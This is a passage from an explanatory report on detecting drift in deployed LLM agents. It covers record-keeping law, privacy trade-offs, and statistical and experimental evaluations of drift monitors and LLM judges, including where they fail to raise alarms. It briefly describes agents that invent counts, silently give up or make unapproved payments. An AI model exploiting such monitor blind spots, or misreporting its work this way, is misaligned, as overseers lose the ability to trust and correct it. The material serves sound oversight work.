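Suppose the hiring agent's log holds a time, an applicant number and a result for each application, and the deployer keeps it for six months. That meets the deployer's retention duty, which covers whatever logs the system generates. It is less clear whether the provider has met Article 12, because three fields are a poor basis for identifying a substantial modification. If the share of applicants shortlisted fell from 20 to 14 per cent, the log would show the fall but not its cause. The supplier might have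 changed the model, somebody might have rewritten the instructions, the agent might have started reading applicants' social media through a new connector, or this year's applicants might have been weaker.

Deleting logs after six months can also hide slow drift. If the shortlisting rate fell by half a percentage point a month, it would fall six points in a year, but the remaining logs would show only about half of that. Keeping monthly totals would be a simple solution, if someone calculates them before the deployer deletes the logs.

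Some evidence suggests that deployed agents also fall short on accountability. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments reliably let people trace each consequential action to a human, confine it to what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. A rejected applicant's complaint could depend on all of these abilities, and the three-field log would be little help.

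### Banks and the exclusion of agents

US banks document, test and monitor the models they rely on, a practice called model risk management. Three federal agencies revised their guidance on it in 2026. *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

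A hypothetical bank might use an agent to read loan applicants' payslips, enter their income into a credit-scoring model and draft the decision letters. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent. If the agent switches from entering after-tax income to entering pre-tax income, the scores will rise even though the scoring model is unchanged. Ordinary model monitoring might flag the higher incomes, but the explanation would be in the agent's prompts and tool calls, which the guidance does not cover.

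The guidance is also not enforceable. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that non-compliance with it will not result in supervisory criticism. Still, banks can't treat the exclusion as permission to ignore agents. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* quotes the passage that leaves controls for excluded tools to each bank's risk management and governance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean that agents remain subject to the general expectations for banks. It adds that the agencies were planning a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. For now, US banking supervision covers agents only through those general expectations, and this guidance does not list records to keep.

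When an EU bank deploys a high-risk system, it meets the AI Act's monitoring duty by complying with financial-services rules on internal governance. When the bank is the provider, it must keep the logs with the documentation that financial-services law already requires, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This saves the bank from running two compliance systems, but it doesn't add any log fields for detecting drift.

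### Voluntary guidance on agent logs

The most specific advice on agents is voluntary and creates no duty to keep records. NIST, the US standards body, began an initiative on agent standards in 2026, and its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has proposed work on how identification, authentication and authorisation should apply to agents. The centre also raises the problems of how to make logs of an agent's actions resistant to tampering and how to link those actions to the person who authorised them. Singapore's voluntary IMDA framework extends identity management to agents so that institutions can track each agent and establish who is accountable for it.

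Voluntary guidance also divides the work among the companies involved:

- **The model's developer** should announce material changes to the model, such as further training.
- **The agent's developer** should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls and their arguments, outputs, results and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected.
- **The deployer** should adapt the logging to its own setting, protect the logs from alteration and set up alerts. It should also renew the agent's credentials when the agent or its model changes.

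If everybody followed this advice, the deployer of the hiring agent could check most of the explanations for its falling shortlisting rate. But the law doesn't require developers to follow it, so a deployer that wants these records should ask for them in its contract.

### Privacy and confidentiality

A full log of the hiring agent would contain CVs, interview notes and perhaps mentions of illness or pregnancy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires institutions to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep it only as long as necessary. An institution can't justify storing every prompt indefinitely just because one might someday help explain a change in behaviour.

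Agent records often contain information about employees too. The accounts-payable agent's logs show which clerk started each run, and could show how long a clerk took to confirm a bank account. According to VDE, a German technical association, the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to inform affected workers and their representatives, and to use the provider's information when they carry out a data protection impact assessment. National law can go further. In Germany, an employer with a works council generally needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff.

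Business secrets create a similar problem. An invoice may contain prices that the buyer and the supplier agreed to keep confidential, and sending a copy to an outside monitoring company might breach that agreement.

Drift towards discrimination is especially hard to detect. To find out whether the hiring agent is shortlisting fewer disabled applicants each month, the deployer has to know which applicants are disabled. The 2026 amendment allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such data exceptionally to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The deployer must restrict access to the data and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must not share the data with other parties, which seems to rule out using an outside monitoring service to process it. After deletion,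 the deployer could keep monthly shortlisting rates for large groups, but it could not recalculate them in a different way.

### Technical compromises and their cost

Storing a hash instead of the text hides the content, but a hash cannot show how much the text changed or in what way. Correcting a comma in the agent's instructions changes the hash as completely as deleting a rule about matching orders. Hashes of short, predictable data also offer little privacy. An eight-digit bank account number has only 100 million possible values, so anyone with an ordinary computer could hash them all and find the match.

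A keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key, largely prevents such guessing. One of the accounts-payable office's main concerns is whether the account paid matches the account in the ledger. If the software stored keyed hashes of both, a monitor could count how often they differed without seeing either number. The software would have to remove spaces and other formatting differences before hashing, or the monitor would report changes that never happened.

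Redaction replaces sensitive details with labels and leaves the rest of the text readable. Investigators can still see that an agent has become more willing to guess, but crude labels can remove evidence of drift. If the software replaces every account number with the word "account", investigators can't tell whether the agent paid the account in the ledger or one from its own notes. Consistent labels such as "account A" and "account B" preserve the difference. However, an institution that keeps the list linking labels to accounts still holds personal data when the accounts belong to individuals. Updating the redaction software can also change the text in the logs, which can look like a change in the agent.

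Encryption with separate keys keeps the full content but restricts who can read it. The Bindschaedler and colleagues recorder leaves basic metadata such as the tool's name and the time readable, and encrypts the content of each event. It derives the keys in two steps, first for each batch of events and then for each event:

$$K_t = \mathrm{HKDF}(\text{master}, t), \qquad k_{t,i} = \mathrm{HKDF}(K_t, i)$$

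HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys from a secret. $K_t$ is the key for batch $t$, and $k_{t,i}$ is the key for event $i$ in that batch. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys, which reveal nothing about the other events. But if a court orders the operator to hand over $K_t$, the recipient can read the whole batch. The paper therefore claims selective disclosure only for audits in which the operator cooperates.

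This arrangement suits investigations better than continuous monitoring. An auditor needs some reason to choose those three events, and a monitor that cannot read the content has to find that reason in the metadata. A monitor with all the keys could search the content for drift, but the institution would lose much of the protection. To erase an event, the operator has to delete the encrypted content itself. Destroying only the event's key is not enough while the master secret survives, because the operator can derive the key again. The hash chain remains intact after the deletion because it links only the metadata records.

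An operator can therefore keep content briefly and metadata for much longer, for example prompts for 30 days and tool names, times and versions for two years. The metadata lets the operator track slow changes in how often the agent searches the ledger or refers an invoice to a clerk. But if those counts reveal a problem in the fifth month, the prompts that might have explained how it began have been deleted. The operator can reduce this loss by preserving content whenever an alarm goes off, or by calculating measures from the content before deleting it, such as whether the account paid came from the ledger. However, it must choose those measures in advance, and a new kind of drift may require one it did not anticipate.

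A 30-day limit may also conflict with the AI Act once its duties apply. If a high-risk system automatically writes full prompts into its logs, the six-month minimum seems to cover them unless data protection law requires earlier deletion. Providers are better off deciding before deployment which content enters the log, because a deployer may not be free to delete it early. The institution also needs a reason to keep metadata for long periods, because two years of times and user names show in detail when each clerk worked.

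## How drift is inferred from records: statistics, simulation and their limits

An operator can run a simple test for drift using only tool names and call times, which can often be kept for longer than prompts. Suppose that 70 per cent of the accounts-payable agent's calls to the ledger and the payment service are normally ledger reads, 25 per cent are ledger searches and 5 per cent are payment writes, which move money. In a later window of 200 calls, the agent makes 120 reads, 50 searches and 30 payment writes, so the share of payment writes has tripled to 15 per cent. The operator needs to know whether chance could explain the increase and, if not, whether the agent has changed or is just being given different work.

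### Choosing what to count

The operator first has to choose whether to count single calls, sessions or daily totals. Single calls are plentiful, but counting them ignores their order. If the agent began to pay first and search the ledger afterwards, the counts of searches and payments would stay the same. The operator could detect that change by tracking the share of sessions in which a search came before the payment. Daily totals are easy to compare with month-end peaks, but if an agent goes wrong at nine in the morning, they won't show it until the evening.

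The operator also has to decide which runs belong to the same agent. In *Runtime Intent Drift*, a design post from the software vendor Aurva, Mandal attaches each baseline to a named job in a particular environment. At every restart, cloud systems replace the processes that do the job, so a baseline tied to one process would have to start over. Mandal also separates test systems from production, because test systems get much less traffic and engineers use them at odd hours.

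Values such as customer numbers need normalising before counting, because otherwise every new customer would look like new behaviour. In Mandal's example, `/customers/10291/orders/7` and `/customers/88420/orders/9` both become `/customers/:id/orders/:id`. But too much normalising can hide drift, just as crude redaction can.

Separate counts of each field can miss a change in how the fields combine. Mandal describes a workload that divides its traffic evenly between two outside sites, with 90 per cent reads at site A and 90 per cent writes at site B. If the workload started writing to A and reading from B, the totals for each site and each action would stay the same, and only the counts for each combination of site and action would change.

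### Building the baseline

A baseline has to be long enough to include the agent's rarer actions. If payment writes make up 5 per cent of calls and calls are independent, a sample of 20 has a 36 per cent chance of containing none, and the next payment would look like new behaviour. Mandal proposes at least seven complete days and 20 relevant events, spread over at least three different hours of the day. He acknowledges that a week is too short to model weekly or seasonal patterns. An office that pays most of its suppliers at the end of the month would need several months of records to learn how much month-ends vary.

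The mean and standard deviation are often poor summaries of an agent's activity, because one large nightly job can inflate both until nothing looks unusual. Mandal suggests using the median instead, and measuring spread by the median distance from it.

If 5 per cent of past events were of some unusual kind, an alarm for every such event would go off in about 87 per cent of 40-event runs, even if the agent's behaviour had not changed. It is better to measure how much the share of these events normally varies from run to run, and check whether the current run is outside that range.

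A gap in the records can look like a change in behaviour or like no change. If file logging is off, the agent's file activity is unknown, and a baseline that records it as zero will cause an alarm when someone turns logging on. Mandal's design reports such data as missing and starts a new learning period when the data becomes available.

### Comparing a new window with the baseline

The chi-squared test compares the observed counts with the counts that the baseline predicts:

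$$\chi^2=\sum_i \frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

Here $O_i$ is the number of calls observed in category $i$, and $E_i$ is the number expected. For 200 calls, the baseline predicts 140 reads, 50 searches and 10 payment writes, so

$$\chi^2=\frac{(120-140)^2}{140}+\frac{(50-50)^2}{50}+\frac{(30-10)^2}{10}\approx 42.9$$

There are 2 degrees of freedom, because the total and any two of the counts determine the third. Chance alone would then produce a value above 5.99 in only 5 per cent of windows, so 42.9 is very strong evidence against chance if the calls are independent. Payment writes contribute 40 of the 42.9 because they rose by 20 calls from only 10. Reads contribute much less because they fell by 20 from 140.

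Penn State's *Lesson 16* gives an example with the opposite result. If 60 per cent of students are women and a sample of 100 contains 53 women, the statistic is 2.04. This is below 3.84, the 5 per cent critical value for two categories, so the sample could easily have been drawn at random.

The chi-squared statistic grows with the number of calls, which makes it a poor measure of how large a change is. With the same percentages in a window of 2,000 calls, it would be 429. Jensen-Shannon divergence depends only on the shares. It measures how far two distributions are from their average:

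$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of category $i$ in the baseline, and $q_i$ is its share in the new window. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and $\ln 2$, about 0.693, when they have no category in common. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) recommends the divergence for comparing values across datasets because its range is fixed.

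For the accounts-payable agent the divergence is 0.015, which is more than random variation would usually produce. With 200 independent calls, random variation would exceed roughly 0.004 in only 5 per cent of windows. An operator who looked only at the scale would probably ignore the result, because it is only about 2 per cent of the maximum. The threshold therefore has to depend on the number of calls in the window. One practical way to set it is to calculate the divergence for many past windows of the same size and choose a level that few of them exceeded.

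A threshold borrowed from another system can fail badly. *Qualixar OS* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, uses Jensen-Shannon divergence to monitor language models that score other models' work, and suspends a scorer when the divergence exceeds 0.877. This threshold comes from another framework, where it was calibrated on 18,000 agent sessions. With natural logarithms, as in the formula above, the divergence cannot exceed 0.693, so the alarm would never go off. With logarithms to base 2, the maximum is 1, but even a workload that switched 95 per cent of its traffic from one service to another would reach only 0.71 if the remaining 5 per cent moved the opposite way.

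A cumulative-sum test is better suited to small changes that last, because it carries evidence over from one day to the next. The statistical software company JMP gives the version for an increase:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t-k)$$

Here $z_t$ is how many standard errors day $t$'s count is above the baseline, and $k$ is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from accumulating. The sum starts at zero, and an alarm goes off when it exceeds a threshold $h$.

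Suppose the agent makes 200 calls a day and its daily payment writes rise from 10 to 13. A chi-squared test on a single day gives about 1, which is unremarkable. But 13 is 0.97 standard errors above the baseline, so a cumulative sum with $k=0.5$ rises by 0.47 a day and passes the alarm threshold, $h=5$, on the eleventh day. Real counts would vary around 13, so the alarm might come some days earlier or later.

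### Calls within one session

All these calculations treat calls as independent, but calls in the same session share a request, a prompt and often an invoice. In the earlier example, the agent attempted a second payment because the payment service had rejected the £8,400 transfer. A session in which a clerk asks about old invoices may contain no payment writes, while one that clears a backlog may contain dozens.

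The usual correction is the design effect, which measures how much clustering inflates the variance:

$$\mathrm{DEFF}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{\mathrm{DEFF}}$$

Here $m$ is the average number of calls per session, $n$ is the number of calls, and $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the number of independent calls that would carry about the same information. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines the intraclass correlation $\rho$ as the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters (here, sessions).

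If the 200 calls came from 20 sessions of ten calls and $\rho$ were 0.3, the design effect would be 3.7. They would be worth about 54 independent calls, and dividing the chi-squared statistic by 3.7 would leave 11.6, still above the 5.99 threshold. If they came from five sessions of 40 calls, the design effect would be 12.7 and the statistic would fall to 3.4, so the same 30 payment writes would be weak evidence of any change. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that substituting the effective sample size is only a first approximation, so a result near the threshold needs a model that represents the sessions directly.

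That paper also describes a published safety test in which failures were strongly clustered. Testers flagged 4 of 328 prompts, or about 1 per cent, but the model failed in about half of its sampled responses to one of them. Repeating that prompt would have produced many more failures without showing that the problem affected more prompts.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correlation to repeated runs of agents, where results vary both because some tasks are harder than others and because the agent is inconsistent on the same task. If most of the variance is between tasks, repeating the same few tasks adds little information, so a baseline needs a wider range of tasks.

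### The same alarm from an unchanged agent

Even a test that handles sessions correctly can only show that the mix of calls has changed. Suppose routine requests lead to payment writes in 2 per cent of calls, and payment requests in 22 per cent. If payment requests account for 15 per cent of calls, the overall share of payment writes is

$$0.85\times 0.02+0.15\times 0.22=0.05$$

Now a colleague goes on leave and the office sends the agent that person's payment requests, which raises their share to 65 per cent:

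$$0.35\times 0.02+0.65\times 0.22=0.15$$

The share of payment writes rises from 5 to 15 per cent, as in the worked example, though the agent treats each kind of request as it always has. From tool names and times alone, the operator can't distinguish this from an agent that has become more inclined to pay. With the prompt records, the operator can sort the calls by type of request and compare each type with the same type in the earlier window. In the new window, 130 calls from payment requests and 70 from routine ones should produce 30 payment writes, and the agent made 30. If payment requests still accounted for 15 per cent of calls, 30 writes would be three times the expected number.

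A change in workload can also hide drift. If payment requests fell to 5 per cent of calls while the agent's rate of payment writes on routine requests doubled to about 4 per cent, the total would stay near 5 per cent and no alarm would go off. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found the same effect when monitoring answer quality. When quality declined mildly in only one topic, a monitor that tested each topic separately detected the decline, but one that pooled all topics never did, however much of its budget went on careful scoring.

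Sorting prompts or judging the quality of outputs often requires another language model, and that model can change too. In Li's experiments, telling the scoring model to be stricter lowered average scores for summaries by 0.10 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator who saw only the scores might have blamed the product that wrote the summaries. Li's solution is to have the current scoring model regularly rescore a fixed set of items that people have already scored. Because the items are fixed, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the scorer. This only works if the checks are frequent enough. With 200 items, the method wrongly flagged the product in none of 60 runs in which only the scorer had changed, but with 50 items checked a quarter as often, it did so in 48 of 60.

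After allowing for workload, the operator should compare the time of the change in behaviour with the log of changes to the model, instructions and permissions. AWS recommends showing anomalies and deployment events on the same dashboard. A match in time is useful but easy to overrate. If somebody changes the agent on one working day in five, at random, about half of all periods of three working days will include a change, so many false alarms will seem to have an explanation. Running the same requests through the old and new versions in a test system is a much better check.

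### Small changes and repeated tests

Small changes require a lot of data. For a change in a proportion from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the approximate number of independent calls needed is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

The constants correspond to a two-sided 5 per cent test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Detecting a rise in payment writes from 5 to 15 per cent takes about 53 calls. Detecting a rise from 5 to 6 per cent takes about 3,900 calls, or 20 working days at 200 calls a day. With a design effect of 3.7, it would take 73 working days. The formula also assumes that the operator knows the baseline rate exactly. If the operator has to estimate it from an equally long earlier period, each period needs about 8,200 independent calls. The agent might therefore make unnecessary payments for months before the operator could be confident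 that the rate had changed.

Testing more often helps only if the threshold is adjusted for the number of tests. If an agent hasn't changed and each daily test has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 working days is 64 per cent. Li measured this effect using a test that compared a rolling window of scores with a baseline after every new observation. The test raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of unchanged streams, and in 67 per cent on a second dataset. Li calls this test the industry default, though the experiments don't establish how many companies use it.

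A betting test allows continuous checking. Imagine starting with £1 and betting on each call that the agent's share of payment writes has risen above 5 per cent. The stake triples the money after a payment write and reduces it by about 10.5 per cent after any other call. If the true share is 5 per cent, the game is fair:

$$0.05\times 3+0.95\times 0.895\approx 1$$

Ville's inequality limits the chance of *ever* reaching £20 in a fair game to 5 per cent, so the operator can check the total after every call without raising the false-alarm rate above that. If the true share of payment writes were 15 per cent, the total would typically reach £20 after 40 to 50 calls. The guarantee requires the chance of a payment write to be no more than 5 per cent at every call, whatever happened before. Calls within a payment session would break that condition, so the operator would do better to bet on whole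 sessions.

A detector that rarely raises false alarms can still be of little use if it misses real changes. In Li's main experiment, a betting test raised false alarms in 3 per cent of unchanged streams, and a carefully calibrated relative of the cumulative-sum test did so in 8 per cent. However, the second test detected a subtle change in the scoring model in only 8 per cent of runs.

### Many agents and few real cases

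A further problem is that most alarms can be false when real drift is rare. Suppose an institution tests 1,000 agents daily, and one agent-day in 10,000 involves a drifted agent. The test has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and catches drift 90 per cent of the time. Over ten days, or 10,000 agent-days, it produces about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of alarms are true. If each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, staff spend about five hours a day on them and find a real case roughly once every 11 days.

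The general formula for the share of alarms that are true, called precision, is

$$\text{Precision}=\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of cases that are actually bad, TPR is the share of bad cases the detector catches, and FPR is the false-alarm rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) shows how misleading a high score can be. One detector that read records of tool calls had an AUROC of 0.879, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. If 2 per cent of sessions were attacks, only 7.6 per cent of its alarms would be true, with about 12 false alarms for every real one.

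Precision also depends on what the harmless sessions look like. The same detector's precision would be 11.7 per cent if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9 per cent if they all looked suspicious. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the mixed test sets. Precision measured on such a set would be far too high an estimate for an office where attacks are rare, and the same arithmetic applies to drift.

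Because drift lasts, operators can require an alarm on two consecutive days. In the fleet of 1,000 agents, this would raise the share of true alarms from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent if results on different days were independent. Often they won't be, because month-end payments, for example, can last several days and would set off a false alarm on each of them. Comparing each agent with its own previous month-ends would help more than waiting for another day.

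### The Agent Stability Index

An operator with several measures of behaviour has to combine them or watch each one separately. The best-known figures for agent drift come from an attempt to combine them, the Agent Stability Index, which Rath proposed in January 2026. It has 12 measures in four groups:

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs for equivalent inputs; similarity of written reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy |
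| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools the agents call; in what order; with what arguments |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | How often agents agree; how many messages a handover takes; whether each agent keeps to its usual tasks |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in output length; new types of error; how often a person has to intervene |

Each measure is on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index averages the three measures in each group and then applies the weights:

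$$\mathrm{ASI}=0.30\,\bar C+0.25\,\bar T+0.25\,\bar I+0.20\,\bar B$$

The four terms are the group averages, in the order of the table. Rath calculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and counts an agent as drifting when the index is below 0.75 in three consecutive windows. If the window moved forward one interaction at a time, three consecutive windows would share 48 of their 50 interactions, so requiring three would add little protection against false alarms.

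Averaging also hides large changes in one group of measures. Suppose the accounts-payable agent began to call different tools, in a different order and with different arguments, so that all three tool measures fell to 0 while every other measure stayed at 1. The index would be exactly 0.75, which isn't below the threshold, so no alarm would go off. The coordination measures, which make up a quarter of the index, don't apply to an agent that works alone.

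Other ways of combining scores can exaggerate a change. A common formula treats each score as an independent chance that something is wrong, so four scores of 0.3 for the same event combine to 0.76. Mandal avoids this by grouping related signals and keeping only the highest score in each group. For a few important measures, such as payments to accounts outside the ledger, separate alarms with suitably strict thresholds are easier to interpret than either method.

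Rath reports that, across 847 workflows (412 in general office automation, 289 in financial analysis and 146 in compliance monitoring), detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions. The reported task success rate was 87.3 per cent in stable systems and 50.6 per cent in drifting ones, a relative drop of 42 per cent.

Rath simulated all 847 workflows, modelling the behaviour of agents based on GPT-4 and Claude 3 systems. The simulation's parameters determined which answers were correct. The results show what would happen if agents behaved as the model assumes. They are not evidence that deployed agents lose 42 per cent of their task success, or that drift typically begins after 73 interactions. Some of the paper's wording makes this easy to miss. Its limitations section refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and observation windows of up to 18 months,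 but the methods section describes simulated work over equivalent periods.

Human interventions roughly tripled in the drifting systems, from 0.31 to 0.98 per task, but this result is also partly circular, because the intervention rate is one of the 12 measures used to decide whether a system counts as drifting. The index is useful as a list of things to measure, but an operator who adopted it would have to work out their own weights and threshold from real records.

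### Baselines and explicit rules

Another approach is to check each action against explicit rules about the agent's purpose and permissions. The accounts-payable office might limit payments to £10,000, require a clerk to confirm new bank details and forbid the agent to read staff records. Rules don't need any history, so they work from the agent's first call. A single violation is enough to justify an alarm, and a clerk can see why it went off. Unlike a baseline, rules can also catch an agent that has behaved badly since its first day.

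Baselines are useful because nobody can list every harmful change in advance. For the Claude agent that ran the vending business, a baseline of prices from the first few days would probably have made the slide towards zero obvious. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) describes a 300-step simulation in which an agent's mix of six tools changes, though it never takes a forbidden action. The paper's conclusion that no rule-based system could distinguish the first 50 steps from the last 50 is true of rules that check each action alone. But a limit on the number of payments per hour is also a rule, and it could catch a change in the mix.

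An agent's permissions are often too broad to describe its purpose. Mandal notes that AWS advises customers to start with ready-made access policies, which may allow more than a particular job needs, and to tighten them after seeing what the job uses. This is a good way to combine the two approaches. After three months, the office could remove the permissions the agent has never used, and any later attempt to use them would fail and leave a record. Staff would have to watch for legitimate tasks that happen only once a year.

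Both methods would miss drift in which the agent uses its normal tools in their normal proportions for a purpose nobody approved, such as paying one favoured supplier ahead of the others. Mandal proposes turning the agent's written description into a scope that software can check, but his tests have so far included no valid example of this kind of drift, so nobody knows how well the idea works. The check would also depend on the description being up to date.

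Most institutions should use rules before baselines for actions that could cause serious harm, since a baseline can only raise an alarm after the behaviour has begun to change. Baselines are more useful for the many permitted actions that matter only when they become more or less frequent. Mandal's first version would detect new or unusually large activity but not the disappearance of normal activity, because missing calls usually mean that a system is idle or has failed. This gap would be serious for the accounts-payable agent, whose most dangerous change might be to stop searching the ledger before it pays. The office could cover this case with a rule requiring a matching search before every payment.

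### Slow drift and agents with no history

A baseline that is updated every month can hide slow drift. Suppose an agent makes 4,000 calls a month, and the share that are payment writes rises by a quarter of a percentage point each month, from 5 to 8 per cent over a year. The difference between two consecutive months would vary by about half a percentage point through chance, so a monthly comparison would rarely detect the rise. Compared with the original baseline, the last month would have about 320 payment writes instead of the expected 200, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain.

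AWS recommends updating the baseline weekly for agents that developers are still changing, and monthly or less often for stable ones. But the agents that change most are also the most likely to drift, and frequent updates would make that drift part of the baseline sooner. The operator can keep the original baseline and compare new behaviour with both the original and the updated one. An alarm raised only by the comparison with the original would suggest slow change, which may reflect harmless business growth or may need correcting.

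Mandal would require a reviewer to approve any new kind of behaviour before it enters the baseline. Each approval creates a new version of the baseline and leaves the old one unchanged, so there is a record of what counted as normal at any time and who accepted the change. Reviewers can still make bad decisions, because someone who sees only one small change at a time can approve a long series of them.

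Some agents don't run long enough to have a baseline. A coding agent might start, fix one fault and shut down within ten minutes. If the same job runs hundreds of times, the operator can build a baseline from all the runs and compare each new run with it. Mandal's prototype returns no verdict for a job without history, and under his proposed rules even a busy new job would need a week before most comparisons began. Until then, the operator can compare the new job with similar jobs or with its own test results, though neither will match its real work closely. For an agent created for a one-off task, the operator has to rely on rules and on the permissions granted at the start.

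## Controlled experiments on drift detectors

An operator whose new agent has no history might use the baseline of a similar agent. Dubey (2026) tested this in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* by moving a monitor from one language model to another while keeping the tasks and tools the same. The transferred monitor did little better than chance and raised false alarms on 75 per cent of healthy runs.

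Like most experiments on drift detectors, this one tested for failures within a single run. An operator has to recognise such failures before measuring whether they are becoming more common.

### A monitor that reads each step

Dubey collected 2,823 runs from agents based on four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The paper states in one place that every run used real tools, but in another that 770 did. In many runs, the test software introduced a failure at a known step. It made the agent repeat itself, caused a series of tool errors, changed the agent's goal or corrupted the information it received. Three of the four models are small enough to run on a local computer, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

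The monitor turns each step into a list of numbers, 43 in the basic version. Thirty-two summarise the step's text, four describe how uncertain the model was about its words, and the rest record the type of action, the time it took, the length of the output and any error. The monitor trains only on healthy runs, learning to predict the next step's numbers. It then adds up its prediction errors over time, as in the cumulative sum test for a small rise in daily payments. It keeps separate sums for text, uncertainty and actions, and raises an alarm when any of them passes a threshold that about 5 per cent of healthy runs would reach. Separate sums avoid the averaging problem of the Agent Stability Index.

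Suppose the accounts-payable agent normally searches the ledger once and then pays. A second search would be only slightly surprising, but by the fifth search the summed surprise would probably have passed the threshold.

The monitor's success depended on the type of failure. Across nine collections of runs, it caught between 48 and 100 per cent of loops and between 17 and 100 per cent of tool-error cascades. It caught 66 to 86 per cent of sudden goal changes in four of the five collections that contained them. It did much worse when a tool returned the wrong document (0 to 20 per cent) or a garbled result (5 to 50 per cent), because the agent often carried on as usual. Adding nine measures of tool-result content raised detection of corrupted content from 27 to 58 per cent. No monitor that scored the surprise at each step detected slow changes of goal, the failure that most resembles drift.

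The monitor also works better when a run continues for many steps after a failure begins. When at least nine steps remained, it caught 40 percentage points more failures than a simpler monitor that ignored earlier steps. With three steps or fewer, the advantage was 9 points. This was a serious problem on AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from other researchers, where 61 per cent of failures ended within three steps. The monitor's AUROC there was 0.745, but at a threshold meant to allow 5 per cent false alarms it caught only 4.8 per cent of failures, about as many as random flagging would.

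### Moving a monitor to another model

In the transfer test, Dubey calibrated the monitor on healthy runs of an agent based on Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to one based on Llama 3.1 8B. The monitor's AUROC was 0.527, close to chance. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, so the monitor could detect the Llama failures and the Qwen calibration had caused the low score. The monitor also performed at chance when transferred from the larger Qwen model to the smaller one. That result is harder to interpret because the monitor reached only 0.556 on the smaller model even after recalibration.

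Fitting the monitor takes less than two seconds, so most of the work in recalibrating it is collecting enough runs known to be healthy. An operator that replaces the accounts-payable agent's model can expect a burst of alarms from a monitor like this one. The alarms would suggest that something had changed, but wouldn't show whether the agent had become worse at paying invoices.

Measures of word-level uncertainty matter much less than the tool results. Removing them made no difference to the AUROC in four collections that included them, so an operator seems to lose almost nothing if a model supplier withholds that information.

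### A language-model judge and a statistical monitor

A common alternative is to have a second language model read the agent's steps and judge whether something has gone wrong. Dubey first assumed that such a judge would catch 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flag 2 per cent of healthy cases. In a test on 161 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 55 per cent of failures and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of healthy cases.

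The judge and the monitor missed different failures. The judge caught all 21 cases in which the agent's goal had changed, but only 18 per cent of the cases with corrupted context. The monitor caught every corrupted-context case in the same collection. A plausible explanation is that a change of goal is obvious to a reader who knows the task, while corrupted information can look reasonable in a single step and still disturb the pattern of the run.

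This is a good reason to use both, but combining them cheaply is difficult. Dubey simulated a system in which the monitor sends only suspicious steps to the judge. With the judge's assumed error rates, the system caught 82 per cent of the failures that judging every step would have caught. With the measured error rates, it caught 43 per cent, though it made 6 per cent as many calls to the judge. An operator that wants to save money this way should first measure its own judge's error rates.

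### Unplanted failures and simple checks

Planted failures may be easier to detect than natural ones. Dubey therefore ran 30 tasks without planting any failures, at a setting that makes the model's output more random. Eleven runs failed. In seven of them the agent silently gave up, in three it invented a count, and in one it mixed in unsupported material. The monitors caught one of the three invented counts and ranked the failed runs as equally suspicious as the healthy ones or less so. Even after recalibration at that setting, they raised false alarms on 36 per cent of healthy runs.

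Five lines of code that checked whether the agent had produced a final answer caught all seven silent failures and flagged none of the healthy runs. In a larger comparison, two other checks also did well, one that recalculated the agent's stated total from the tool results and one that tested whether the agent had made every call the task required.

| Detector | Failures caught | Healthy runs wrongly flagged |
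|---|---|---|
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| Recalculated total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculated total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

The comparison favours the checks because Dubey wrote them after looking at these failures. On 120 later runs with new tasks, the two checks together still caught 93 per cent of failures and flagged none of 64 healthy runs. They also worked without adjustment on the Llama agent, where the borrowed monitor had failed, although there were only ten healthy runs to test for false alarms.

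These results support using explicit rules wherever an operator can state what a correct run must contain, but the accounts-payable office can't write a rule that checks whether a letter to a supplier was tactful.

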